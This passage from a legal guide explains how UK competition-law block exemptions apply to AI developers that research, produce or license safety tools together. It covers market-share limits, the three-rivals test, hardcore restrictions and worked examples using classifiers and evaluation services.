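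If the agreement does not provide for joint exploitation, Article 6 requires each party to have access to know-how that the others had before the project began, as far as it is indispensable for exploiting the results. According to the CMA, know-how may be indispensable if a party has no other effective way to exploit the results. The parties do not have to share all their know-how, but they must identify what is indispensable. The owner may charge for access, as long as the price does not effectively prevent it.

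Know-how here means a package of practical information that comes from experience and testing. It must not be generally known or easily accessible, and it must be significant and useful for making products or applying technologies. The parties must also describe it fully enough for someone to check that it meets these requirements.

Secret training methods can easily meet this definition. Suppose two developers find a way to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but it works only with example conversations that one of them generates by a secret process. If the other developer has no effective substitute, the agreement must give it the right to use that process. The owner may be unwilling to grant that right in exchange for an exemption, since the process might also make the rival's models better at ordinary tasks.

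Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are a harder case. They are secret and valuable, but it is arguable whether a file of numbers is a package of practical information. Even if it is, a partner will often not need another party's weights. If the joint method works on any capable model, each developer can apply it to its own. A partner's claim to another party's weights is strongest when the joint tool is a modified version of that party's model.

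Developers can reduce the risk by building the tool on a model whose weights are already public. A developer that owns the model could also keep it on its own servers and let the other party run the tool there, arguing that the Order requires a right to use the know-how, not a copy of it. A university that has agreed to use the results only for research does not exploit them, so article 6 gives it no right to a developer's secrets.

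### Joint exploitation of the results

If the parties agree to exploit the results jointly, article 6 does not apply, but article 7 adds its own conditions. Exploitation includes making or distributing a product that comes out of the research (a "contract product" in the Order), applying a technology that comes out of it, and licensing the rights or know-how needed for any of these activities. The parties exploit results jointly if they use a common team, appoint a third party together or divide the work among themselves.

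The parties to a joint research agreement may jointly exploit only results that are indispensable for making the product or applying the technology. The results must also be know-how or be protected by intellectual property rights. If three developers create a safety classifier, its code and training data would normally qualify. A survey of what banks would pay for the classifier would not, because nobody needs it to make the product.

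If the agreement puts one developer in charge of making the classifier, it must require that developer to fill the other parties' orders. This duty does not apply if a joint team or a jointly appointed distributor sells the classifier, or if the parties have agreed that only its maker may sell it.

The parties can also leave exploitation to a later agreement, provided it is between the same parties and the original agreement met the Order's conditions. If a fourth developer joined only to help sell the finished classifier, the later agreement would not fit this part of the definition.

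### Hardcore restrictions

Article 10 lists the hardcore restrictions. An agreement must not have any of them as its object, directly or indirectly.

| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| Limiting a party's other research, either in an unconnected field or, once the project is over, in the same or a connected field | After a joint interpretability project, neither partner may study the subject for two years |
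| Limiting output or sales | Partners in a safeguards project agree how many models each may release in a year |
| Fixing the price of a contract product, or the fee for licensing the technology to others | Partners who sell a joint classifier separately agree on a minimum price |
| Limiting where or to whom a party may make passive sales (sales to customers who approach it unprompted) or license the technology | One partner must turn away any hospital that asks for the classifier |
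| Limiting active sales (sales that the seller seeks out) in areas or to customers not exclusively allocated to one party | Neither partner may advertise the classifier to schools |
| Making a party refuse customers allocated to another party because they would resell elsewhere in the UK | A partner must refuse a Welsh reseller that plans to supply England |
| Making it difficult for users or resellers to buy from other resellers in the UK | A partner must disable copies that customers bought from another reseller |

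Most of these restrictions are about how the parties sell what they have developed, so a group that publishes its safety findings and sells nothing has little reason to include them. Where the parties sell together, the Order allows some of the coordination this requires. For example, if a joint team distributes the classifier, the parties may fix the price the team charges its immediate customers.

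The ban on limiting output or sales is more likely to affect safety agreements. Suppose three developers agree to research better safeguards together for a year and promise not to release a more capable model until they finish. The Order might cover the research alone, but the promise limits output or sales, so article 11 removes the exemption from the whole agreement, including harmless terms about staff and computers. The developers would have to delete the promise before the Order could cover the agreement.

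None of the exceptions would cover the promise, because they all require the parties to exploit the results jointly. For instance, they allow production targets for a jointly produced classifier and a ban on selling competing classifiers during joint exploitation. A general-purpose chatbot would neither result from the safeguards research nor compete with a classifier. The Order also has no exception for restrictions with a safety purpose. Moving the promise to a separate letter would probably make no difference, since article 10 also covers restrictions that arise in combination with other factors under a party's control.

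The CMA considers an agreement with a hardcore restriction, such as this promise, likely to fall within the Chapter I prohibition and unlikely to satisfy section 9. The promise would not be unlawful merely because it is a hardcore restriction, however. Citing the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ping Europe v CMA* (2020), the CMA accepts that a hardcore restriction is not necessarily a restriction by object. To satisfy section 9, the developers would have to show that the promise itself is likely to produce benefits. They could not rely on the value of the joint research, because they could do that research without promising to delay their models.

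### Limits on independent research

Partners may want assurance that none of them will save its best ideas for a private project. The Research Order lets them agree not to do separate research in the project's field, or in a connected field, while the project lasts. When it ends, each must be free to do such research alone or with others. Restrictions on research in unconnected fields are hardcore restrictions at any time.

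Two developers with an 18-month project on detecting deception could therefore promise not to run separate projects on the same subject during those 18 months. They could not extend the promise by a year or agree that neither would later work on deception with the AI Security Institute. They also could not ban each other from unrelated research, such as weather forecasting, even during the project.

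The Order does not define a field or a connected field. Capability research is arguably connected with safety research, since developers often study the same models for both. On that reading, a ban on separate capability research during the project would not count as a restriction on research under article 10. But developers would be unwise to use the Order to arrange a general pause. The ban might indirectly limit the output of new models, which is a hardcore restriction. The CMA could also conclude that the safety project was mainly a cover for restricting technical development.

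The Order sets no maximum length for the research either. A safety institute with no planned end could therefore stop its members from doing separate research on its subject for many years. The longer that restriction lasts, the stronger the CMA's reasons would be for asking whether the agreement still satisfies section 9.

### Excluded restrictions

Some less serious terms, called excluded restrictions, are not exempt. If a court could separate such a term from the agreement, the rest of the agreement keeps the exemption. The parties then have to assess the term individually, and the CMA does not presume that it is unlawful.

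A promise not to challenge the validity of UK intellectual property rights is an excluded restriction if it covers rights relevant to the research and applies after the research is complete, or if it covers rights that protect the results and applies after the agreement expires. Research partners may be the people best placed to know that a patent was granted by mistake, and the Order is designed to leave them free to challenge it. The agreement may still allow the other parties to end it if one party brings a challenge.

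A promise not to license the product or technology to third parties is also an excluded restriction, unless at least one party exploits the product or technology in the UK. Developers might want such a promise for a program that automatically finds ways around a model's safeguards, because criminals could use the program. If one of the developers uses it at a laboratory in London, the exemption can cover the promise. If they use it only in California and supply nothing based on it to the UK, the promise needs its own assessment.

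### The CMA's powers

As under the Specialisation Order, the CMA can demand information within ten working days and cancel the exemption. The Research Order does not exempt hazardous material from the duty to answer, so a request could cover findings that the parties keep under tight control. The CMA sends some requests in draft where practical and appropriate, which would give developers a chance to propose a narrower request or a safer way to provide the material.

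When the CMA cancels an exemption, the agreement remains exempt for the period before the decision takes effect. But breaching a condition, such as the one on access to results, cancels the exemption without any decision by the CMA.

### Dates, amendment and review

Parties had until the end of 2024 to adapt agreements that already existed when the Order came into force on 1 January 2023 and that met the conditions of the old EU regulation. The test for companies that compete in innovation applies only to agreements made on or after 1 January 2024.

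*The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026* (SI 2026/369) added Scottish procurement rules to the definition of passive sales, which include bids for public contracts, with effect from 1 May 2026. Two developers now plainly restrict passive sales if they agree that one of them will not bid when a devolved Scottish authority invites tenders for their jointly developed classifier. The amendment did not change the conditions on access to results or know-how.

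The Research Order expires at the end of 31 December 2035, but the Secretary of State must review it and publish the first report by the end of 2027. The review must assess whether the Order has achieved its objectives, whether they remain appropriate and whether less regulation could achieve them. Developers who want an exception for dangerous findings could make their case in that review. The CMA can also recommend changes at other times, but businesses that ask it for an earlier review will have to explain what harm waiting would cause.

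## The 25% market-share limit and the three-rivals test

Joint research between rivals must also pass a test of market power before the Research Order exempts it. If the partners compete in existing products or technologies, they may together have no more than 25% of any relevant market when they make the agreement. If they compete in innovation, at least three outsiders must be doing comparable research or be able to do it. Partners who compete in neither way face no limit while the research lasts.

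An agreement that fails a test loses its automatic exemption but does not become unlawful. The partners then have to assess it individually. In the CMA's example, two vehicle component makers had 35% of their market, but their joint research was still probably lawful.

### Finding the right test

Article 8 of the Order contains both tests. Partners can apply it in four steps:

1. They list each product or technology that the project may produce, and the existing products that it could improve, substitute for or replace.
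2. If at least two partners sell one of those existing products, or would probably start to within three years, all the partners add up their shares of that market. The total must not exceed 25%.
3. If the project aims at a new product or technology, or at a goal too broad to be a product, they check whether at least two of them are pursuing it separately or would be able and likely to. If so, they need three outside rivals.
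4. If neither the second nor the third step applies to them, they face no threshold.

A project that would improve an existing product and create a new one may have to pass both tests. A market counts under the 25% limit only if at least two partners compete in it, so one partner's 60% share does not matter if no other partner sells there or is likely to enter. The CMA would accept board minutes, press releases and a record of entering related markets as evidence of whether a partner is likely to enter.

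A product is new only if it does not yet exist and would create its own market. The CMA's example is a vaccine against a virus that previously had none. Many safety tools are not new in this sense, however original the method. A technique that stops chatbots from leaking passwords improves an existing product, and a program that automatically attacks models to find their weaknesses may replace paid testers.

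The aim of an R&D cluster either cannot be defined as a specific product or technology, or is substantially broader than the products on one market. Two clusters compete only if their aims are the same or substantially the same. "AI safety" is probably too general for this comparison, since research on biological misuse and research on how models represent facts have different aims. With a narrower description, fewer partners count as competitors, but fewer outsiders count as rivals too.

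### One interpretability project under each test

Suppose two developers with 18% and 14% of AI model sales plan to study what happens inside a model when it gives a false answer. If they want to make their existing models more truthful, the project improves a product that both already sell. Their combined share is 32%, so the Order does not exempt the agreement.

They might instead plan a separate monitor that a bank could attach to any company's model. If nothing like it exists, and banks would buy it in addition to what they already buy, the monitor is a new product. The 32% then no longer matters, but the developers need three rivals who are working on a similar monitor or could do so. If the monitor would replace tools that banks already buy, the relevant market is monitoring tools. Two developers with no sales in that market have a combined share of 0% and meet the 25% limit, even if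 both were about to enter it.

However, the monitor could also count as an improvement to the models that banks attach it to. The Order covers any existing product "capable of being improved" by the result, and that wording is broad enough to support this reading. When the CMA assesses an agreement individually, it considers the market for a final product only if the new component is a key part of it and one of the partners has market power there. The Order's definition does not include these conditions. Developers with large shares of model sales would therefore take a risk if they checked only their share of the market for monitoring tools.

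If the developers have no product in mind and want to understand how models represent truth, the project is probably a research cluster. Two developers who each have a team working on this question compete in innovation. They need three rivals with substantially the same aim, unless the research is too basic to restrict competition.

No threshold applies if the developer with an 18% share works with a university neuroscience department that has useful methods but could not study large models without a developer's help. The department does not compete with the developer, because it sells no models and would not pursue the research on its own. A university with its own interpretability group may compete with the developer in innovation if it is an undertaking, and their agreement would then have to pass the three-rivals test.

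The contract's statement of purpose is evidence of what the research is for, but it would be weak evidence if it described a broad scientific aim while the work plan listed improvements to the developers' current models.

### The markets for AI models and safety tools

The CMA's merger decisions are a useful starting point for defining the market. In 2024 the CMA reviewed Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection, a smaller AI developer. It examined in detail both foundation models, which companies train on vast amounts of data for a wide range of tasks, and the consumer chatbots built on them. Foschi's *CMA clear Microsoft’s hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review* attributes the clearance to the degree of competition in foundation models and to Inflection's weakness as a competitor.

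These two products need not be the relevant markets for a research agreement made in 2026. The CMA described a supply chain with four levels: inputs such as computing power, the development of models, their release, and their use in products. It also distinguished frontier models, which advance the state of the art, from models for more specific purposes. Businesses often pay for access through a programming interface, while many consumer services are free or available by subscription. These products could belong to separate markets if customers would not switch between them. The geographic market could be the UK or a wider area, and a developer's share may be very different in each.

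The same decision lists safety as one measure of a model, along with response time and efficient use of computing power. This supports treating a safety improvement as an improvement to the model, which means the partners must count their model sales. There is a stronger case for a separate market when customers buy the tool separately. Developers that build classifiers only for internal use do not yet supply that market, but they may be potential competitors in it.

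### Calculating the shares

Under article 9, partners calculate their shares from the value of sales. If those data are not available, they may use estimates based on other reliable information, such as units sold or research spending. For example, if two developers spend £30 million and £20 million a year on research into a type of tool that nobody sells, and the whole industry spends £250 million, their combined share would be 20%, although it is difficult to find out what the other developers spend.

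A free chatbot can have millions of users and no sales. The Order does not settle whether its supplier has a market share of zero or whether sales data count as unavailable. The cautious course is to calculate market share by both sales and usage, and to rely on the exemption only if both figures are within the limit.

The table below uses invented figures to show how the limit works. Customers spend £2 billion a year on foundation models, of which £1.2 billion goes on frontier models. Developer A sells £240 million of foundation models, B £180 million, C £120 million, D £80 million and E £60 million. A, B and C sell only frontier models, and D and E sell none.

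| Partners | Share of all foundation models | Share of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12% + 9% = 21% | 20% + 15% = 35% |
| A, B and C | 12% + 9% + 6% = 27% | 20% + 15% + 10% = 45% |
| All five | 12% + 9% + 6% + 4% + 3% = 34% | 20% + 15% + 10% = 45% |
| C, D and E | 6% + 4% + 3% = 13% | 10% |

A and B are within the limit only if the market includes all foundation models, and even then adding C would put them over it. Three smaller developers are within the limit on either market definition. A project to improve existing models that included all the leading developers would almost certainly exceed the limit, because together they would have most of the market.

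The date of the agreement can also change the result. Partners calculate their shares using figures from the previous calendar year, so an agreement signed in December 2026 depends on sales in 2025, and one signed in January 2027 depends on sales in 2026. If that year does not represent a partner's position, they use the average of its shares over the last three years. The CMA gives the example of a market where suppliers bid for contracts and the result of one bid can move a supplier's share from 0% to 100%. A sudden shock to supply or demand could also make the year unrepresentative.

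A developer whose share rose from 4% to 9% and then 20% would have an average share of 11%. Fast growth alone is a weak reason to use the average, because the latest year's share is probably a better measure of the developer's position than the earlier ones.

When a developer licenses its technology to others, the CMA counts the licensees' sales towards the developer's share of the technology market. If a developer sells 5% of all classifiers, and companies that license its method sell another 15%, its share is 20%.

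### Shares of connected companies

Each partner must include the shares of its connected undertakings. These include any company in which it has more than half the voting rights, can appoint more than half the board or has the right to manage the company's affairs. Companies that have such power over the partner are also connected, as are the other companies they control. If developer A in the table had a parent that sold another £100 million of foundation models, A's share would be 17%, and its combined share with B would be 26%, above the 25% limit.

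When several companies jointly control a venture, they divide its market share equally among themselves, whatever the size of their stakes. If three companies control a venture with 6% of the market, each adds 2 percentage points to its own market share.

Alphabet owns both Google and Google DeepMind, so the two are connected. If Google DeepMind joined a safety project, the partners would have to count all of Alphabet's sales in the relevant market.

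Microsoft and OpenAI are harder to classify. In the Inflection case, the CMA treated them as no longer distinct, because an investment in 2019 had enabled Microsoft to materially influence OpenAI's policy. But material influence is a merger-law test, and an investor can meet it with far less than half the votes. The CMA also investigated the partnership itself in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* reports that the CMA found it had no jurisdiction, and describes OpenAI's non-profit founder as still in control. If so, Microsoft and OpenAI were not connected under the Order, and a project between OpenAI and another developer would not have had to include Microsoft's sales. Voting and board rights can change, so partners should check them again when they sign.

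Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA found that Google does not have material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, and took the same approach to Amazon's investment. An investor without material influence is very unlikely to have most of the votes or the right to manage the company. On those facts, Anthropic would not have to add Google's market share to its own, although both market shares would count if the two companies were partners in the same project.

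Large projects may require many such checks. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models* reports that by April 2024 the CMA had identified 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia.

### Paid-for research

If one partner pays another to do the research, the partners must also count the market share of any other undertaking with which the financing party has a research agreement on the same product or technology. This applies even if the Order does not cover that other agreement.

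Suppose a developer with 12% of the market for classifiers pays a start-up with 2% to improve them. The developer has a separate agreement about the same improved classifier with a company that has 13%. The three companies' combined share is 27%, which is over the 25% limit. If the developer and the start-up were doing the research jointly, only their own shares would count, and their combined 14% would be within the limit.

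Developers that fund research together can exceed the 25% limit even if the researchers sell nothing. For example, if three developers with 10%, 9% and 8% of model sales jointly pay a university to make their existing models safer, their combined share is 27%. A single developer that pays the same university faces no threshold if it and the university do not compete.

### Counting the rivals

Companies that competed only in innovation faced no market-share threshold under the EU regulation that the Research Order replaced. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy explains that the CMA saw this as a risk to dynamic competition, in which companies invest in research to win future sales. Under the new test, an agreement between the only companies that could do the research is not automatically exempt.

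Partners can reach three rivals by counting competing research projects, outsiders able to start one, or both. A project already under way counts only if it is comparable with the partners' own. The CMA considers its size, stage and timing, the resources and experience behind it, and whether its results are likely to reach the UK. If the partners are a year from launch, a project six to eight years from launch may not be comparable. But the company behind it could still count as an outsider able to do the research, because the project's size, stage and timing are irrelevant to whether the company is able.

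These factors help establish whether the rivals put competitive pressure on the partners. A rival does not have to meet all of them.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic planned a joint programme to understand how large models represent goals. The table lists some outsiders they might count towards the three rivals. In its Inflection decision, the CMA named the first four as suppliers that had released increasingly large models.

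| Outsider | Reason to count it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Google | It has the staff, models and computing power | Its investment in Anthropic may make it a weaker rival |
| Microsoft | It has the staff, models and computing power | Its investment in OpenAI may make it a weaker rival |
| Meta | It has the staff, models and computing power | The partners need evidence that it could do this kind of research |
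| Nvidia | It has developed models as well as chips | The partners need evidence that it could do this kind of research |
| A university group | It already studies the same question | It may be unable to study the largest models |
| The UK AI Security Institute | It has technical experts who test advanced models | It may put no competitive pressure on companies |

The two developers could probably find three rivals here. If Google joined the programme, they would need to count Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, or replace one of them with a university group or another developer. If Microsoft joined as well, only two companies on the list would be left. The test becomes harder to pass as more developers join, even though a safety programme may be more useful with more members. If eight organisations in the world could do the research, at most five could join.

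A foreign developer can also be a rival, but research with no prospect of reaching the UK may not be comparable. Research might count as reaching the UK if the developer publishes a tool that British companies can download.

Partners may not count a competing project toward the three rivals if one of them also takes part in it, including by funding it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably could not count research that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds with their money. A university with such a grant might still count as an outsider able to do the research, if it could do so without the two companies.

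The Order does not settle whether a rival's research counts as competing when one of the partners has invested in that rival. For example, Google and Meta might want to count Anthropic's research as competing with their joint project, even though Google has invested in Anthropic. Buying shares in a company is arguably different from paying for a particular project.

### Objections to the three-rivals test

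The test had critics before the CMA published its final guidance. The consultation on the draft opened on 25 January 2023, according to the CMA's *Draft guidance on Horizontal Agreements* (2023). The Order was already in force, so critics could hope to change only the explanation of the test. The CMA's *UK competition law* (2022) reports only three written submissions to the 2022 consultation on the CMA's plans for the two Orders.

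Potter, Ford and colleagues argued in *Open consultation on the CMA’s draft guidance on Horizontal Agreements*, a response for the City of London Law Society, that companies cannot be expected to know enough about their rivals' research, which is often highly confidential. They welcomed the option of counting outsiders able to do the research, but thought companies would still have to guess at others' abilities and that this uncertainty could deter useful cooperation.

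Linklaters' *CMA Consultation on draft Guidance on Horizontal Agreements* (2023) added that public announcements about research tend to be limited and optimistic. The firm warned that if companies could not identify enough rivals, the prudent course might be to drop the project. The two responses are not independent, because two of the five lawyers responsible for the society's response worked at Linklaters.

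The CMA responded in the final guidance by describing the evidence it would accept. Partners may rely on press releases, published business plans and the trade press. They may also use their own analysis if it rests on reliable information, such as independent market reports. The CMA observed that companies planning joint research often know their industry well enough to identify who else could do the research.

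Potter and colleagues also asked whether a company's announcement of strong financial results, or a round of public funding, would be enough. The CMA answered that neither is enough alone. The partners must connect strong results to the company's ability to do the relevant research, and must show that the company will have access to the public money. Meta's profits would therefore not prove that it could study how models represent goals, but published papers by its researchers on a similar question would help.

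This answer makes the test easier to apply to research that leading AI developers could do, because much of the evidence about their staff and models is public. It helps less with specialised tools that only a few private start-ups might be able to build. The test applies in only one of the Guidance's examples, where nobody else could do the research, so companies have no worked example of a close case.

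The European Commission proposed a similar test but dropped it. Clifford Chance's *The new EU and UK competition regimes for horizontal cooperation agreements* (2023) reports that respondents had heavily criticised the test as unworkable. The EU exemption has no market-share threshold for companies that compete only in innovation, though regulators can withdraw the exemption in individual cases. If only two developers in the world could build a new safety tool, their joint research could therefore qualify for automatic exemption in the EU but not in the UK.

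### How long the exemption lasts

Once the partners have passed the relevant test, the exemption lasts as long as the research. If they exploit the results jointly, it continues until seven years after they first put a resulting product or technology on the UK market. The Order does not define when that happens, so it is unclear whether publishing a free tool would start the seven years.

Growth in market share does not end the exemption during this time. Two developers who start with 20% of the market can reach 50% and remain exempt, unless the CMA cancels the exemption for their agreement.

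After seven years, the partners must have no more than 25% of any market to which the product belongs, even if they faced no threshold at the start. If they are over the limit when the seven years end, the exemption ends at once. This could happen to partners who created the market for a new monitoring tool, because they may still make most of the sales.

Partners who are within the 25% limit when the seven years end but exceed it later stay exempt for the rest of that calendar year and the next two. Suppose a jointly developed classifier first went on sale in the UK in June 2025, and the partners have 22% of the market when the seven years end in June 2032. If they pass 25% in October 2032, they stay exempt until the end of 2034.

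The Order expires at the end of 2035, which may cut these periods short. Unless ministers extend or replace it, partners whose product first goes on sale in the UK in 2027 or later will not get the full grace period. If the product first goes on sale in 2029 or later, they will not get the full seven years either.

### Developers who join later

The Order applies its tests when the partners enter into the agreement and has no rule for a developer that joins later. Suppose two developers with 9% and 8% of a market start a joint project in 2026, and a third with 11% joins in 2028. If the 2026 shares still count, the combined share is 17% and the exemption continues. If the third developer's arrival creates a new agreement, the combined share is at least 28%, provided the first two have not lost market share, and the exemption does not apply.

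The case for a new calculation is stronger, because otherwise two small companies could sign an agreement that passes easily and then admit the largest developers in the industry. A newcomer can also change the result of the three-rivals test, because it may have been one of the three rivals the original partners counted. Until a court or the CMA decides the question, the partners should repeat both tests with current figures before they admit anyone, and assess the enlarged agreement individually if it fails.

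## Producing or licensing shared safety tools

Developers who have researched a safety tool together can often go on to make and sell it under the Research Order. Two other orders may exempt arrangements that start with a tool one developer already has, or with a service that needs no joint research. *The Competition Act 1998 (Specialisation Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022* covers some agreements to produce things together or for one another. *The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026* (the Technology Transfer Order) covers licences between two companies. Both exempt competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 20%, and competitors will usually have to count their sales of AI models as well as of the tool. The largest developers will therefore often exceed the limit and have to assess their agreement individually.

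### Three types of specialisation agreement

In a unilateral specialisation agreement, one company wholly or partly gives up making a product and buys it from another, which agrees to make and supply it. Suppose two developers each build a classifier to detect misuse, and one scales back its own and buys its rival's. It need not close its classifier team, because the CMA regards a lower volume of production as enough. If it kept running its own classifier as before and bought the rival's as a second check, it would probably have given nothing up, so the Order would not cover the purchase. Such a purchase is also unlikely to restrict competition, though.

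In a reciprocal specialisation agreement, each company gives up making a different product. One developer could build the misuse classifier for both, while the other builds a program that attacks models to find their weaknesses. Each must buy the other's tool. In one of the CMA's examples, two manufacturers each drop a product but do not supply each other. The CMA treats this as a restriction by object because the manufacturers have agreed to stop competing in both products.

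In a joint production agreement, companies make a product together. Four developers could use one to run a service that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. None of them would have to give up any production of its own. The Order does not define joint production, so they could run the service through a common team or a jointly owned company.

Companies can make a joint production agreement to enter a new market. Unilateral and reciprocal specialisation agreements require the companies to be active on the same product market already, and developers that build safety tools only for their own models may not meet that requirement. In another example, the CMA says two companies that make an ingredient only for their own use are not actual competitors in that ingredient. The developers could reply that they both sell AI models, and that the Order does not say the shared market must be the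 market for the tool. The wording supports this argument but is not conclusive.

All three types of agreement may include exclusive terms. A developer can promise to buy classifiers only from its partner, and the partner can promise not to supply competitors outside the agreement. The partner's promise cannot cover customers who compete with neither of them, such as hospitals. The agreement may also include licences that the parties need to carry it out, as long as licensing is not its main object.

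### Whether testing a model counts as production

Production includes the preparation of services, which the Order defines as activities "prior to and with a view to the provision of services to customers". The CMA gives the example of creating or operating a platform for a service. Providing the service is outside the Order unless the parties distribute it jointly, which they can do through a common team or a non-competing distributor that they appoint together.

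A joint service that sells safety tests to banks and start-ups fits these definitions well. Writing the tests and setting up the computers count as preparation, and a joint team can then sell the service.

It is less clear whether developers produce anything when they only test their own models. A product can be an intermediate service, so they could argue that the joint team produces tests and that each developer is its customer. The opposing argument is that the real customers are the people who use the models, who never buy a test. On that view, testing is one step in preparing each model, and the developers do not produce the models jointly.

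The developers have the better argument if a separate company runs the tests and charges each of them. If a common team tests its members' models without charge, its work looks more like research. The Research Order expressly covers technical testing, so the developers could try to rely on it instead.

### The 20% limit and the market for models

Under the Specialisation Order, the parties' combined share must not exceed 20% of any relevant market. As under the Research Order, they calculate it from the previous calendar year's sales. The relevant markets are the market for the shared tool and the market for any other product that a party sells and uses the tool as an input for. The CMA explains that parties could otherwise stay within the limit in the tool's market while shutting out competitors in the other product's market or raising those competitors' costs.

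A classifier that screens every request to a chatbot is clearly an input to the chatbot. Test results are also an input if a developer uses them to correct a model before release, because they help produce the model even though no part of the test ends up in it. The parties to an evaluation service should therefore count their model sales.

Under the Specialisation Order, one party's market share can be enough to exceed the 20% limit, whereas the Research Order counts a market only if at least two partners compete in it. In one CMA example, two companies jointly make an ingredient for two different final products, and each has more than 20% of its own final market. The Specialisation Order does not cover their agreement, even though they do not yet compete with each other in either market. Similarly, a developer with 25% of model sales could not use the Order to run an evaluation service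 with a small testing company if the developer used the service for its own models.

Suppose three developers agree in December 2026 to run a joint evaluation service that will test their own models and sell tests to other companies. In 2025 customers spent £50 million on such tests, and one of the three developers sold £4 million of them, or 8%. Customers also spent £2 billion on AI models that year, including £140 million, £120 million and £80 million on the three developers' models. The developers' combined share of the model market is 7% + 6% + 4% = 17%, so they are within the limit on both markets.

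In 2027 customers spend £3 billion on models, and the three developers sell £270 million, £240 million and £150 million. Their combined share is now 22% (9% + 8% + 5%). Parties that start within the limit and later exceed it stay exempt for the rest of that calendar year and the next two. The 2027 sales are first used in calculations made in 2028, so the developers can argue that they first exceeded the limit that year and are exempt until the end of 2030. The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2026), which is about technology licences, counts the years this way in a similar example. A more cautious reading would count from 2027 and end the exemption a year earlier.

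If the three developers sold tests only to others and never used the service for their own models, only the market for tests would count.

Whether an agreement is exempt can depend on which Order applies. Two developers with 12% and 9% of model sales are within the Research Order's 25% limit, so they could develop a classifier together and then produce it jointly. If one of them instead bought the other's existing classifier for its models, they would need the Specialisation Order, and their combined 21% share would exceed its limit.

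### Prices, output and customers

The Specialisation Order has three hardcore restrictions.

| Hardcore restriction | Example | What the parties may still agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing prices for the shared tool when selling it to third parties | Two developers sell a joint classifier separately but agree on a minimum price | The price to immediate customers, if they distribute the tool jointly |
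| Limiting output or sales | No developer may release a model until the joint service has passed it | How much of a tool one party will give up or make for another; the capacity and production volume of a jointly produced tool; sales targets for joint distribution |
| Allocating markets or customers | One developer sells tests only to banks and the other only to hospitals | No exception |

Unlike the ban on fixing prices, the ban on limiting output does not refer to the shared tool, so a promise to hold back models would probably remove the exemption, as under the Research Order. The exceptions concern only the tool. For example, the developers may agree that their service will test 20 models a year. If they also promised not to release untested models, that figure would limit how many models they could release, and the exception would probably not protect it.

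### Joint services above the limit

Developers over the 20% limit have to consider the likely effects of their agreement. The CMA's concerns include the parties having so much of their costs in common that they can align prices more easily, and raising the price of an input their rivals need.

In one of the CMA's examples, two companies combine their production of an input that accounts for half the variable cost of a final product. Each has a 30% share of sales of the input to other companies and a 20% share of the final market. There is no substitute for the input, and other producers have little spare capacity. The CMA thinks the agreement is likely to restrict competition by shutting out rivals. A joint evaluation service could raise the same concern if smaller developers could not win customers without its tests and had nowhere else to buy them. The risk is much lower if independent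 evaluators offer equivalent tests. The CMA also accepts that high market shares may matter less in a growing market where companies compete by launching new products.

Mobile phone networks are a useful comparison because competing operators share masts and other equipment, for instance through a joint venture between EE and Three. The CMA does not regard such sharing as a restriction by object unless it is a tool for a cartel. Harmful effects are generally unlikely if the operators control their own core networks, can still build infrastructure separately, set their own prices and exchange only the sensitive information the sharing strictly requires.

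By analogy, leading developers would have a reasonable case for sharing test computers and staff if each could run further tests of its own and decided alone what to release. The analogy is less helpful if the joint service also decides which safeguards each model has, because the developers would then stop competing on that aspect of quality. It does not cover a rule making the joint service the only body allowed to certify models, which is a question about standards.

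### Licensing a safety technique to one rival

A developer with an effective safety technique may prefer to license it to a rival and leave the remaining work to that rival. The Technology Transfer Order, which replaced an EU regulation on 1 May 2026, covers such licences until the end of 2038. It applies to an agreement between two undertakings that licenses technology rights so that the licensee can produce particular products. These rights include patents, software copyright, database rights and secret know-how.

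A licence to use a secret training method in a rival's next chatbot fits this definition. According to the CMA, a licence that only allows the rival to do further research does not, nor does a licence to resell software. These views come from draft guidance. The CMA's *Application of the Chapter I Prohibition in the Competition Act 1998* (2026) gives 11 June 2026 as the closing date for comments, with updated guidance to follow.

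Competitors may together have no more than 20% of any market for the products that use the technique. In addition, either their combined share of the technology market must be no more than 20%, or there must be at least three independent competing technologies. Companies that do not compete may each have up to 30% of a market, and for the technology market, the presence of three competing technologies is again an alternative to the share limit.

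A technology's market share depends on how many of the products sold use it. Suppose a developer with 8% of model sales uses its method in all its models. Other companies already license the method for models that make up another 14% of sales, and the developer now plans to license it to a rival with 7%. The two parties' combined share of the model market is 15%, which is within the limit. The other licensees' sales do not count towards that share. But they do count towards the method's share of the technology market, which is 8% + 14% = 22%, so the parties need three competing technologies. A method that no company has yet used in a product starts with a share of zero.

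To count, a competing technology must belong to a third party and put real pressure on the licensor. The CMA would not count obsolete or clearly inferior methods. An early-stage method could count if it is advanced enough for companies to license and use within a reasonable period. An effective method that a university publishes without patenting may not count, because there may be no technology right for anyone to own. Free software based on that method might still count, because someone owns the copyright.

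Parties whose combined share of the product market exceeds the limit cannot use the Order, even if competing technologies are available. For example, a developer with 12% of model sales cannot use it to license a safety method to a rival with 9%, even if ten equivalent methods exist. Parties that meet the conditions at first but later exceed a limit stay exempt for three calendar years after the year in which they exceed it, one year longer than under the Specialisation Order.

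The hardcore restrictions for competitors again cover prices, output, and markets or customers, with some exceptions. The licensor also may not restrict how the licensee uses its own technology. Neither party may restrict the other's research, unless the restriction is indispensable to stop licensed know-how from reaching third parties. That exception could help a developer that licenses a secret program for finding attacks on models and might need to keep outside researchers from learning how it works.

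The exemption does not cover a term that gives the licensor exclusive rights to the licensee's improvements. A term that gives the licensor non-exclusive rights to them is not excluded, so both companies can use an improved version of the safety method. If the licence covers only secret know-how, the exemption ends when the licensor publishes that know-how for the whole industry.

### Licensing pools

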